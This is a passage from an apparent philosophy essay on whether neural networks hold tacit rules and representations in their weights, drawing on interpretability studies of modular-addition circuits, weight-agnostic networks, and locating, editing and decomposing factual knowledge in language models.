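A simpler reply to Davies does not depend on nearness. He argues that there can be no common cause without a shared property. If so, evidence of a common cause is also evidence of a shared property, even if nobody has identified that property. This reply therefore depends on whether language models have common causes.

Budding's evidence comes from a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues, who edited the weights of a language model so that, for example, it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits usually carried over to reworded questions and left most unrelated answers unchanged. Budding considers this evidence compelling but preliminary. She cautions that the results were imperfect, that they concern an early model, GPT-J, and that a later study found that edits worked about equally well in places other than where the original method had located the fact.

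The later finding is a bigger problem for her argument than she acknowledges, because an edit can spread to reworded questions even if the original answers have no common cause. If we add a unit to the separate Eiffel Tower network that receives all three questions and feeds an output unit ROME with a weight of 2, then for every question ROME gets 2 and PARIS gets 1, so the network answers "Rome". The three old connections to PARIS are unchanged. The edit gives the new answers a common cause, but it doesn't show that the old answers had one. An edit that overrides a fact in this way could work equally well in many places, which is what the later study found.

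Removing a component is a better test than overwriting it. If a fact has a common cause, deleting that cause should remove all the answers that depend on the fact and leave other answers alone. Deletion can still mislead because, as Budding points out, several layers of a network often do the same job, so deleting one may change nothing. She suggests that a common cause may be spread over several layers. This is plausible, but without a restriction it makes the condition trivial. Someone could call the three connections of the separate network one spread-out cause, since cutting all of them removes all three answers. One restriction would be to require each part of a cause to contribute to every answer the rule covers. The separate network fails this requirement because each of its connections serves only one question. None of the GPT-J edits Budding describes shows whether the model's stored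 facts would meet it.

The dissertation *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* also denies that networks have tacit rules, but its reasons differ from Davies's. It rejects the common view that networks lack explicit rules and argues that they cannot implement tacit rules, as it defines them. Budding uses "explicit" differently from Cummins. She suggests that a network would, in one sense, have explicit knowledge of a rule it encodes if researchers could in principle describe that rule. For Cummins, a version of CHESS built as a circuit does not represent its rule about the queen at all, but by Budding's standard it would know the rule explicitly, since an engineer could work it out from the wiring.

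### Ramsey's objection

Passing Davies's test would not satisfy William Ramsey, who holds in *Tacit representation and its problems* (a chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, 2007) that cognitive scientists should stop treating tacit representation as representation. He says the idea rests on a close link between a system's dispositions and a kind of knowledge that the system is supposed to represent "inexplicitly" or "tacitly". In Alex Morgan's summary of the argument (*Representations gone mental*, 2013), researchers call a network's stored states representations because those states dispose the network to settle into certain patterns of activity. But physical states of all sorts give things dispositions, and nobody thinks of most of them as representations.

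This draws on Ramsey's job description challenge. Morgan introduces it with the example of a physiologist who says that kidneys use representations to filter blood. After hearing about the kidney's tubes and hormones, we would understand how it filters blood but still wonder what was supposed to represent anything. Ramsey therefore asks what job a state does in a theory, and whether that job is recognisably one of representing. He thinks a representation must be about something, be capable of being wrong, and have content that is relevant to its effects.

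In the shared Eiffel Tower network, the middle unit meets these criteria reasonably well. It is active only when the question is about the tower, and its activity makes the network answer accordingly. The connection from that unit to PARIS meets them less well. We can call the connection wrong if somebody changes its weight so that the network answers "Rome", but it only multiplies one number by another, and we could explain that without mentioning towers.

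Morgan replies that the argument depends on a mistaken picture of explicit representation, which he calls, in David Kirsh's phrase, the "bewitching image of a word printed on a page". Even a conventional computer may store a symbol in arbitrary pieces scattered over memory. The pieces count as that symbol only because of how the processor reads them, and so because of what they dispose the machine to do. If depending on dispositions in this way prevented a network's weights from being explicit representations, it would also rule out the clearest cases of explicit representation.

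This reply, which Morgan offers only as a rough sketch in a footnote, removes one objection to counting weights as representations but gives no positive reason to do so. The processor can fetch the scattered symbol for many purposes, such as printing the word PARIS, comparing it with another word or looking it up in a list of capitals. The weight in the shared network affects only the activation of PARIS, and only when the middle unit is active. So a defender of weights as representations would need to show that a network uses the same stored content in several ways, which again means testing whether the network can reason with it.

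*How do Connectionist Networks Compute* nevertheless argues, from an analysis of particular configurations of weights, that connection weights have representational capacities. The paper treats this as more than a question of terminology because some philosophers hold that computation requires representation, and critics have inferred that if the supposed representations in networks explain nothing, networks do not really compute.

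The review *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation* accepts Ramsey's verdict on tacit representation but denies that theories based on neural networks need that notion. Ramsey allowed that a system has genuine representations if it contains a model of something, as a map models a town. According to the review, networks can contain such models, so they can represent without the tacit notion. Morgan similarly says that much research on networks assumes that a trained network comes to share the abstract structure of its task. Only experiments can settle whether a particular network has such a model and whether the model is in its activations. In a comment on the review, Ramsey denied that he was endorsing networks as the right theory of the mind. He had argued that commonsense beliefs would not exist if the networks he discussed were right, and he added that someone who found this conclusion crazy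 could take it as an argument against such networks.

Cummins could accept most of this, since he had already denied that CHESS represents its rule. He and Ramsey would differ over whether the information that remains explains anything. Describing the dispositions of the two Eiffel Tower networks will not settle this if we count only their answers, which are identical. But predicting what one round of retraining will do to the other answers requires knowing which network is being retrained. The quickest way to describe the difference is that one network has a single cause for everything covered by the rule "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Ramsey could say that the wiring diagram gives the same information without mentioning any rule. He would be right about a network with a handful of connections, but nobody could use such a diagram to predict the behaviour of a language model with billions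 of them.

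## Small networks whose workings have been worked out

A wiring diagram may be enough to explain a network with a handful of connections. Researchers have tried to explain trained networks with hundreds of units in a similar way. They choose tasks so small that they can run the network on every possible input and follow the arithmetic from input to answer. They can then check whether any pattern of activations carries a given content and whether later steps use it. They can also make a good case that no pattern carries it, which is very hard to do for a large model.

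### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers below 113 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, as a clock does with 12. The network had an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input, followed by a layer of 512 ordinary units. It received the numbers as arbitrary labels, so nothing in its input indicated that 4 comes after 3. Trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it eventually got nearly all of the others right.

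The trained network puts the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. In a simplified example with modulus 5, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their angles add up to 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the angle for 2. This matches 3 + 4 = 7, which is 2 modulo 5. No step subtracts 5, because a full turn leads back to the same place on the circle.

The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, which give the point's horizontal and vertical position. For 3 these are −0.81 and −0.59, and for 4 they are 0.31 and −0.95. School trigonometry gives the position of the sum:

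cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) ≈ −0.81

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y* = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) ≈ 0.59

This is the point at 144°. The network then scores every candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between the candidate and that point:

| Candidate | Its angle | Angle from 144° | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 144° | −0.81 |
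| 1 | 72° | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 144° | 0° | 1.00 |
| 3 | 216° | 72° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 288° | 144° | −0.81 |

With modulus 113, one such circle would barely separate the candidates. Neighbours would be 3.2° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. The network uses five circles, on which the step from one number to the next is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. The right answer scores 1 on each circle. If the circles count equally, its total is 5, and an answer that is one too high totals about −2.

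### Which contents have a token

The two numbers to be added have tokens. The network has a row of 128 weights for each number, and when a number appears in the input, the network copies that row into the activations, where the row gives the number's place on the circles. Of all the weights, these rows are most like Cummins's data base, because the input determines which one the network fetches. The sum has a token too, because on each of the five circles, two weighted combinations of the 512 units' activations follow the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The network applies its output weights to these ten combinations to score the candidate answers.

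No activation in the network stands for the modulus, 113. The modulus is in the spacing of the rows around the circles and in the matching spacing of the output weights. An analyst can work it out from the spacing, but no step in the network does. An experimenter who wanted the network to add modulo 97 would therefore have to change the weights for nearly every number. No activation stands for the rule that the answer is the sum, either. If a network were trained to add or multiply depending on a sign in the input, an activation for the sign might mean "add these", but the procedure for adding would still be in the weights. In Cummins's terms, the network executes the rule, as CHESS does when engineers build it as a circuit.

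A wave-like pattern in the activations could be a by-product, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network to see what its answers depended on. They measured the effect by the loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A uniform guess over all 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.73, and the intact network's loss was 0.00000024. When the researchers erased the ten combinations from the activations of the 512 units, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than a uniform guess. When they kept only the ten combinations, the loss fell to half the intact network's. At that layer, the network therefore needs these tokens and nothing else, which is good evidence that it uses no token of the modulus there.

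The network also fits the formula closely. A single circle's waves explain over 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 units. The five cosine waves explain 95% of the variation in the final scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss, so the unexplained 5% is probably noise.

### The same right answers from memory

At first the network memorised its training examples, so after about 1,400 passes through them it got the training pairs right and most other pairs wrong. It did well on unseen pairs only after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

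The network's answers hardly changed between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, but the way it produced them did. Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles' contribution to the scores and measured the loss on the training pairs. The removal raised the loss more and more as training went on, so the network was relying increasingly on the circles to answer the same questions. The two Eiffel Tower networks likewise gave identical answers from differently organised causes. Memorised answers can each have a separate cause, whereas the circles come much closer to Davies's single common cause.

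The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, because memorising takes larger weights than the circles do. Their networks never made the jump without this penalty or something like it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that work on grokking shows most completely how to track a mechanism as it forms. But researchers usually know what to track only because they have already analysed the finished network. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

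### Corrections to the clock

The formula for cos(*x* + *y*) multiplies activations by each other. Ordinary units only multiply activations by fixed weights, but attention can multiply two activations together. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, fixed the attention in some networks so that it could only average its inputs, and these networks still learned to add modulo 59. The paper calls their method the Pizza algorithm, and the method that Nanda and colleagues described the Clock.

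The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle. For 3 and 4 modulo 5, the midpoint is at 252°, and doubling the angle gives 504°, which is equivalent to 144°. For 0 and 2, it is at 72°, which also doubles to 144°. But 3 and 4 are neighbours, so their midpoint is 81% of the way from the centre to the edge, while the midpoint of 0 and 2 is 31% of the way. A midpoint nearer the centre gives a weaker signal, and two numbers exactly opposite each other would give none.

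A Pizza network should therefore fail on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on a circle, much as the CoinRun agent failed when the coin moved. When Zhong and colleagues left such a network only one circle, it got 32.8% of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with normal attention got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference.

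Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the layer of ordinary units on every input, but they did not explain how the layer does it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the layer as performing numerical integration, approximating an integral by adding up many sampled values.

Later work casts doubt on whether trained networks learn the Clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied 703 trained networks and two that Zhong and colleagues had published. They treated all the units that follow the same circle as one group. In both the published Clock network and the Pizza network, the inputs to the group formed a flat disc of halfway points. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Their analysis covers only modular addition.

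They also found that networks form a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring), if they keep the two numbers separate until the numbers reach the ordinary units. Each point on the torus determines both numbers and their order. On the disc, 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 share a point, so the order is lost. Networks that solve the same problem can therefore differ in what they represent on the way to the answer.

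Much the same group had already argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), that the apparently different methods are a single procedure. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each circle similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, though only roughly, and with enough circles just one candidate fits well. They calculated that the number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and counts from trained networks with learned number rows agreed.

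On their view, Clock and Pizza would be two versions of one algorithm, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. So whether two networks execute the same rule depends partly on how finely we describe rules, and tracing every step does not settle the question. The dispute matters less for the question of tokens, because on both accounts the activations carry the operands and then the sum, while the modulus stays in the weights. In a Pizza network, the activations also vary with the difference between the two numbers, but no later step uses the difference, so the network does not represent it in the sense used here.

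A token of the sum can be spread across many units. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with 512 units and no attention to add modulo 23. Each unit follows one circle and, on its own, gives only a noisy, biased signal of the sum. The peaks of the units that share a circle are spread evenly around it, so their errors cancel when the output weights add up the units' signals. He and colleagues liken this to a majority vote. They claim a full account of this type of network, but their proofs mainly concern units that square their input, whereas their experiments used a more common function.

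Circles turn up in other designs too. According to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five frequencies held 98.5% of the strength of a transformer's number rows, compared with about 75% in networks without attention. The study calls such patterns universal, but its comparison used only one random starting point per design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar waves in an image-generating network that adds numbers given as pictures.

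### Multiplication and the analyst's vocabulary

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that networks seemed to need a messier method for multiplication modulo a prime because of the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Earlier studies, which used that order, had not found a small set of circles in these networks.

Modulus 5 shows why the order matters. The powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3 (because 8 is 3 modulo 5), and then they repeat, so these four numbers have the exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their exponents and get 5, which counts as 1 because the powers repeat every four steps. The number with exponent 1 is 2, and 12 is 2 modulo 5. Multiplication is therefore addition on a circle, provided that the numbers go round it in the order 1, 2, 4, 3.

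Nguyen trained a transformer like Nanda's to multiply modulo 113 and analysed it twice. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 units closely followed a single wave. When he reordered the numbers by their exponents as powers of 3, 496 units did, and four circles stood out. An analyst who knew only the usual order could have wrongly concluded that the network had no neat representation of the numbers.

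The claim that Nanda's network has no token of the modulus is safer than the claim about Nguyen's, because erasing everything but the known tokens did not hurt the network's performance. Nguyen's own evidence is how well the waves fit, and he does not report erasing them. He found the mechanism in about 80% of the networks he trained from different random starting points.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises a similar problem for the theory of He and colleagues, which breaks the weights down into waves and so assumes that waves suit the task. Showing that waves *can* solve modular addition does not explain why training finds them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that researchers in this area also have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

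### Wiring without trained weights

In the networks above, people chose the wiring and training set the weights. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, searched for wiring that would let a network do a task without training its weights. They gave every connection in a network the same weight and tested the network with that weight set to −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. They then varied the best networks by adding units or connections or changing a unit's fixed function, and preferred smaller networks when scores were similar.

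The three control tasks were swinging a pole upright on a moving cart and balancing it, walking on two legs over rough ground, and driving a car round a track. The table compares average scores over 100 trials with those of standard networks.

| Task | Wiring | Separate random weights | Random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | searched | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
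| Pole | standard | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walking | searched | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walking | standard | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Driving | searched | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Driving | standard | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

The standard wiring was useless without trained weights, while the searched wiring could do much of each task with every connection set to the same weight. On handwritten digits, a searched network averaged 82.0% accuracy with a random shared weight and reached 91.9% with the best one. A simple linear model with thousands of trained weights reached 91.6%, and a small network designed for images reached 99.3%.

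In the pole network, three units reverse the sign of the cart's position, which is zero at the centre of the track, and so push the cart back towards the centre. Suppose that the signal crosses one connection into such a unit and another out of it. If both connections share a weight *w*, a position *x* becomes −*w*²*x*, which points to the centre whether *w* is positive or negative. If they have separate random weights, the product of the weights is negative half the time, and the network then drives the cart away from the centre. This fits the low scores with separate random weights. Gaier and Ha tried separate random weights first, and thought they had succeeded until they found a bug that gave every connection the same weight.

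This network has a token for the cart's position but none for "stay near the centre". That information is in which units are connected and what function each one applies, not in the value of the weight. This is close to information held in how processing is organised, but it is not control-implicit, because the network has no branches. It is better described as a rule that the wiring executes. The information came from experience, since the search chose among networks by their scores for more than a thousand generations. The driving network also used a separate, trained network that reduced each image to 16 numbers.

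Engineers can put information into wiring without such a search. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture. They started with roughly two million random weights and adjusted them until the network's output resembled one damaged photograph, using no other pictures. Such a network can eventually reproduce almost any picture, damage included, but it reproduces the natural-looking parts much sooner than the noise. Stopping early therefore gives a cleaner picture than the damaged photograph.

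The scores here are in decibels, and a score three higher means about half the squared error. On nine noisy colour pictures, the method scored 29.22 after 1,800 steps, and 31.00 when its output was averaged over later steps and two runs. Two popular methods that need no training scored 31.42 and 30.26. When enlarging a standard set of pictures fourfold, the method scored 29.90, compared with 28.43 for ordinary interpolation and 32.10 for a network trained on many images. It restored all eleven pictures with half their pixels missing better than a rival method did. Deeper networks filled gaps better, but adding connections that skip over layers made the results much worse.

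The random starting weights don't contain information about what photographs are generally like, and no activation represents it. *DeepRED* (2019), which builds on the method, attributes the method's results to the wiring together with early stopping. On one photograph damaged by compression, the defects were mostly gone after 2,400 steps but had returned after 50,000. The number of steps completed therefore carries information about whether the output is still mostly picture rather than defects. This is more like the fault-diagnosis program's arrival at the capacitor step than anything in the modular-addition network, although here people decide when to stop.

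The distinction between wiring and weights can also be unclear. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a method that leaves every weight at its random starting value and learns only which connections to keep. But removing a connection has the same effect as setting its weight to zero, so we can equally describe the method as finding wiring or finding weights.

### Tasks with neat answers

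Modular arithmetic suits this research because it has few inputs, one right answer for each, and a structure that mathematicians already understood. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that larger models use more and bigger mechanisms for harder tasks. For most of what a language model learns, such as which replies sound polite, nobody has a formula to compare with the weights, and nobody can run the model on every input. So even with a complete account of modular addition, we would know little about how much of its knowledge a language model has without representing it.

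Automation may help with this labour. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to take in the raw weights of a toy transformer and predict its output on a given input. Each training step used a different toy network, so the model could not memorise one. The model learned to do this only when the computation was explicitly broken into steps. Predicting a network's output is also easier than stating the rule it executes, since a program can simulate the modular-addition network perfectly without containing any description of circles.

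## Finding and editing facts in the weights of language models

Nobody has a formula for most of what a language model learns, so researchers often begin with a single fact. For example, they look for the weights a model needs to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", change them, and check what else changes. If the model then puts the tower in Rome however they word the question, but still puts the Louvre in Paris, the changed weights behave like one item of knowledge. Such experiments may also help to show whether that item is a stored record that the model reads or a rule it executes to get from the tower to the city.

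### Layers that work like a table

A transformer alternates attention layers with layers of ordinary units, known as feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of its weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared feed-forward layers to a look-up table. Each unit has a row of incoming weights, its key *k*, and a row of outgoing weights, its value *v*. The better the layer's input *x* matches a key, the more active that unit becomes. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its unit's activation *m*:

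output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *m*ᵢ = *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ)

The comparison gives new names to a network's usual arithmetic, so it is useful only if keys and values match patterns that people can recognise. Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 units in each feed-forward layer, or about 134 million feed-forward weights. They picked 160 keys at random and had graduate students read the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key in the tenth layer responded to passages about being part of something, and one in the thirteenth responded to passages ending in a range of times.

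The values fitted the comparison with a table less well. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a prediction of the next word and checked whether it matched the next word of the passage that most activated the unit's key. It almost never matched in the first ten layers, and in the upper layers it matched for at most about 3.5% of units, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical passage also activated hundreds of units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every unit in it. So even if the layers work like a table, a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location is probably not stored in a row of its own.

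### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

1. They run the model normally and record all its activations.
2. They add random noise to the numbers that stand for "The Space Needle" at the start, so that the model can hardly tell what the sentence is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
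3. They add the noise again, but at one layer and one word they put back the activations from the normal run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations carried something the model needed.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations for the last word of the subject ("Needle") at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the output of a feed-forward layer at that word recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention layer.

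The restored activations might only identify the building for the later layers. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored them again while holding the later feed-forward layers at their noisy values for that word. Activations from the lowest layers then no longer helped, but those from higher layers still did. The early activations probably represent "Space Needle", and the feed-forward layers in the middle add the model's stored information about it. Meng and colleagues propose that attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the sentence, where the model uses it.

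### Rewriting one fact

If a middle layer works like a table, it should be possible to change one entry. Meng and colleagues built a method for this, Rank-One Model Editing. For the key, they take the layer's average activations at the end of the subject's name, over 50 short random lead-ins. For the value, they search for an output that makes the model give the new answer but hardly changes how it completes "The Space Needle is a". They then alter the layer's outgoing weights *W* so that the key produces the new value:

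new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The term *v* − *Wk* is the difference between the desired output and the current one. *C* summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it reduces the effect of the change on those keys. The change is "rank-one" because it responds to a single pattern in the input and adds a single pattern to the output.

A tiny layer shows why *C* matters. Let each key be two numbers. Before the edit, the first number is the score for Paris and the second is the score for Rome. If we leave out *C* and move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the scores become:

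| Subject | Key | Paris, Rome before | Paris, Rome after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Colosseum | (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Louvre | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8, 0.6 | 0, 1.4 |

The edit also changes the Louvre's location to Rome, because the Louvre's key resembles the tower's. Keys in a real layer have thousands of numbers each, which makes it much easier to change one subject without affecting others.

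Meng and colleagues tested edits that inserted false facts to which the models had originally given a low probability. An edit succeeded if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They also tested reworded prompts and prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer was still right. The table gives the percentage of successes from 7,500 test cases on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J, which has six billion weights.

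| Model | Treatment | New fact | Reworded | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | none | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | the same, with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | rank-one edit | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | none | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | rank-one edit | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

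After further training, the model either gave the new answer for similar subjects too or failed to give it when the prompt was reworded. The rank-one edit mostly avoided both problems. The edited model could also write text that built on the false fact. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not shift to medicine. Budding took results like these as evidence that language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

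### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

Meng and colleagues found that edits generalised best in the middle layers, where tracing also had its largest effects. But both results were averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. If tracing finds where a fact is, an edit should work better at a layer where tracing has a large effect for that fact.

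Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. These figures probably exaggerate the mismatch, because the edits achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain.

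Hase and colleagues also tried other methods and other kinds of edit, which were less uniformly successful. One kind of edit lowered the probability of the true answer, since knowing where a fact is should help to erase it. Tracing still explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in the edits' success. It was most useful for an edit designed to resemble tracing, in which the model had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, but even there the choice of layer mattered far more.

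Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others, so many layers could hold a fact even though only some do. This fits the separate Eiffel Tower network, where a new unit can outweigh three old connections without changing them. A successful edit therefore shows that changing certain weights is enough to change the answer, but not that the fact was a separate item in those weights, or that it was there at all.

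Such an edit can also be recognisable in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that the rank-one form of the change can help identify the edited layer. An inserted fact may therefore differ in kind from one the model learned in training.

### What follows from an edited fact

Editing a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also change its answers about which country the tower is in, from France to Italy, and where a tourist should fly to see it. Cohen and colleagues called these further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and built tests for them. The leading editing methods often failed to make these changes.

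Some of the tests use another name for the subject, some check that unrelated facts about it stay the same, and some require an inference. The difficult cases are those that need the new fact as a premise. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on questions that need two steps, such as which country the tower is in, and that performance falls further as the number of steps grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead ranks logical generalisation, where a model must combine the new fact with what it already holds, as the hardest category.

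One explanation is that the model normally infers "France" from "Paris", and the edit is too crude to affect that inference. Another is that the model learned separately that the tower is in Paris and that it is in France, in which case changing one fact would not change the other. We can't tell from the failures which explanation is right.

Cohen and colleagues got their best results by simply putting the new fact in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. A fact in the prompt is in the activations, where the model can combine it with other information more easily than it can combine a fact edited into the weights. A fact learned from thousands of documents might also be easier to combine than an edited one, but editing experiments cannot show this.

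### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

A more direct approach is to find the parts that make up a network's weights and remove one instead of overwriting it. But weights can be split into parts in endless ways. Before the edit, the tiny layer above could be split into one part that read the first number and wrote Paris, and another that read the second number and wrote Rome. It could also be split into a part that added the two numbers and gave half the total to each city, and a part that subtracted the second number from the first and gave half the result to Paris and minus half to Rome. Both pairs add up to the same weights, so they give identical answers.

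Parameter decomposition picks the split in which each input needs the fewest pieces. A question about the Eiffel Tower needs one piece in the first split and both in the second. Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) and tried it on three toy models. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used a lot of memory because each piece was as large as the whole network. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many pieces an input would use.

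*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes a method that avoids both problems and tests it on toy models. The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one pattern and writes one pattern. A small extra network estimates how necessary each piece is for a given input, from 0 to 1. The method then weakens the less necessary pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. Training penalises high estimates, so a piece should get one only if weakening it would change the output.

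Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted the method to GPT-2 small and applied it to two sentences, which said that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found three relevant pieces in the first feed-forward layer, two active on Bryant's name and one on "Woods". Suppressing these pieces made the model much less likely to name the right sport and left other examples largely unaffected. But the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

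However, a decomposition based on so few sentences may not isolate the facts. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decomposed a 12-layer model of similar size using two short phrases. Removing any of the pieces badly disturbed the model's behaviour on other text. They fixed this by also training the decomposition on ordinary text and putting everything the phrases did not use into one large remainder.

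Vigouroux and Sharkey studied the phrases "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". The improved method found 248 pieces of the model's weights, some of which mattered only for "np", some only for "pd" and some for both. Removing the pieces specific to either completion erased the completions and hardly changed the model's predictions elsewhere. Vigouroux and Sharkey then took two pairs of these pieces and, within each pair, swapped what the pieces wrote but not what they read. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", but its predictions of "np" and "pd" in unrelated contexts did not change.

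This swap is better evidence than a rank-one edit that the weights contained separate items, because it rearranged what was already there and the method had not trained the pieces to allow it. But the phrases are short, fixed sequences. Davies's condition requires a single cause behind several different answers, and each phrase had only one answer to test. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit, and warn that a decomposition may miss mechanisms when several do the same job.

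### A four-layer model in ten thousand pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split about 28 million of the 67 million weights in a four-layer language model into pieces, leaving out the tables that translate between words and activations. They weakened the unnecessary pieces at random and, for a stricter test, also searched for the combination that would do the most damage. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needed about 205 on average for each word.

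The account is incomplete. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept all the pieces, the model predicted text almost as well as the original. When they kept only the pieces that counted as necessary, it predicted no better than the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. The model withstood a short search for damaging combinations of pieces, but a longer search ruined its predictions. Pieces that seem unnecessary can therefore still matter together, although they argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such search.

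They also edited by hand a piece that was active after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output so that the model would predict "o" next, for a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary training on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. They describe the example as cherry-picked, since this model happened to have a few pieces only for emoticons.

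Other researchers train models in which most weights are zero, so that they don't have to untangle the weights afterward. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the parts of such a model needed for a simple task are about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Removing those parts severely harms performance on the task. In a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), researchers could explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, but could not do the same in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. These results suggest that training can force knowledge in weights into separate, readable parts, but they don't show that ordinary models store it that way.

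All these models are small. The largest one decomposed had 85 million weights, not counting its word tables, a size that Vigouroux and Sharkey themselves call tiny by current standards. GPT-J, the largest model in the editing experiments, has six billion weights.

### How much a weight can hold

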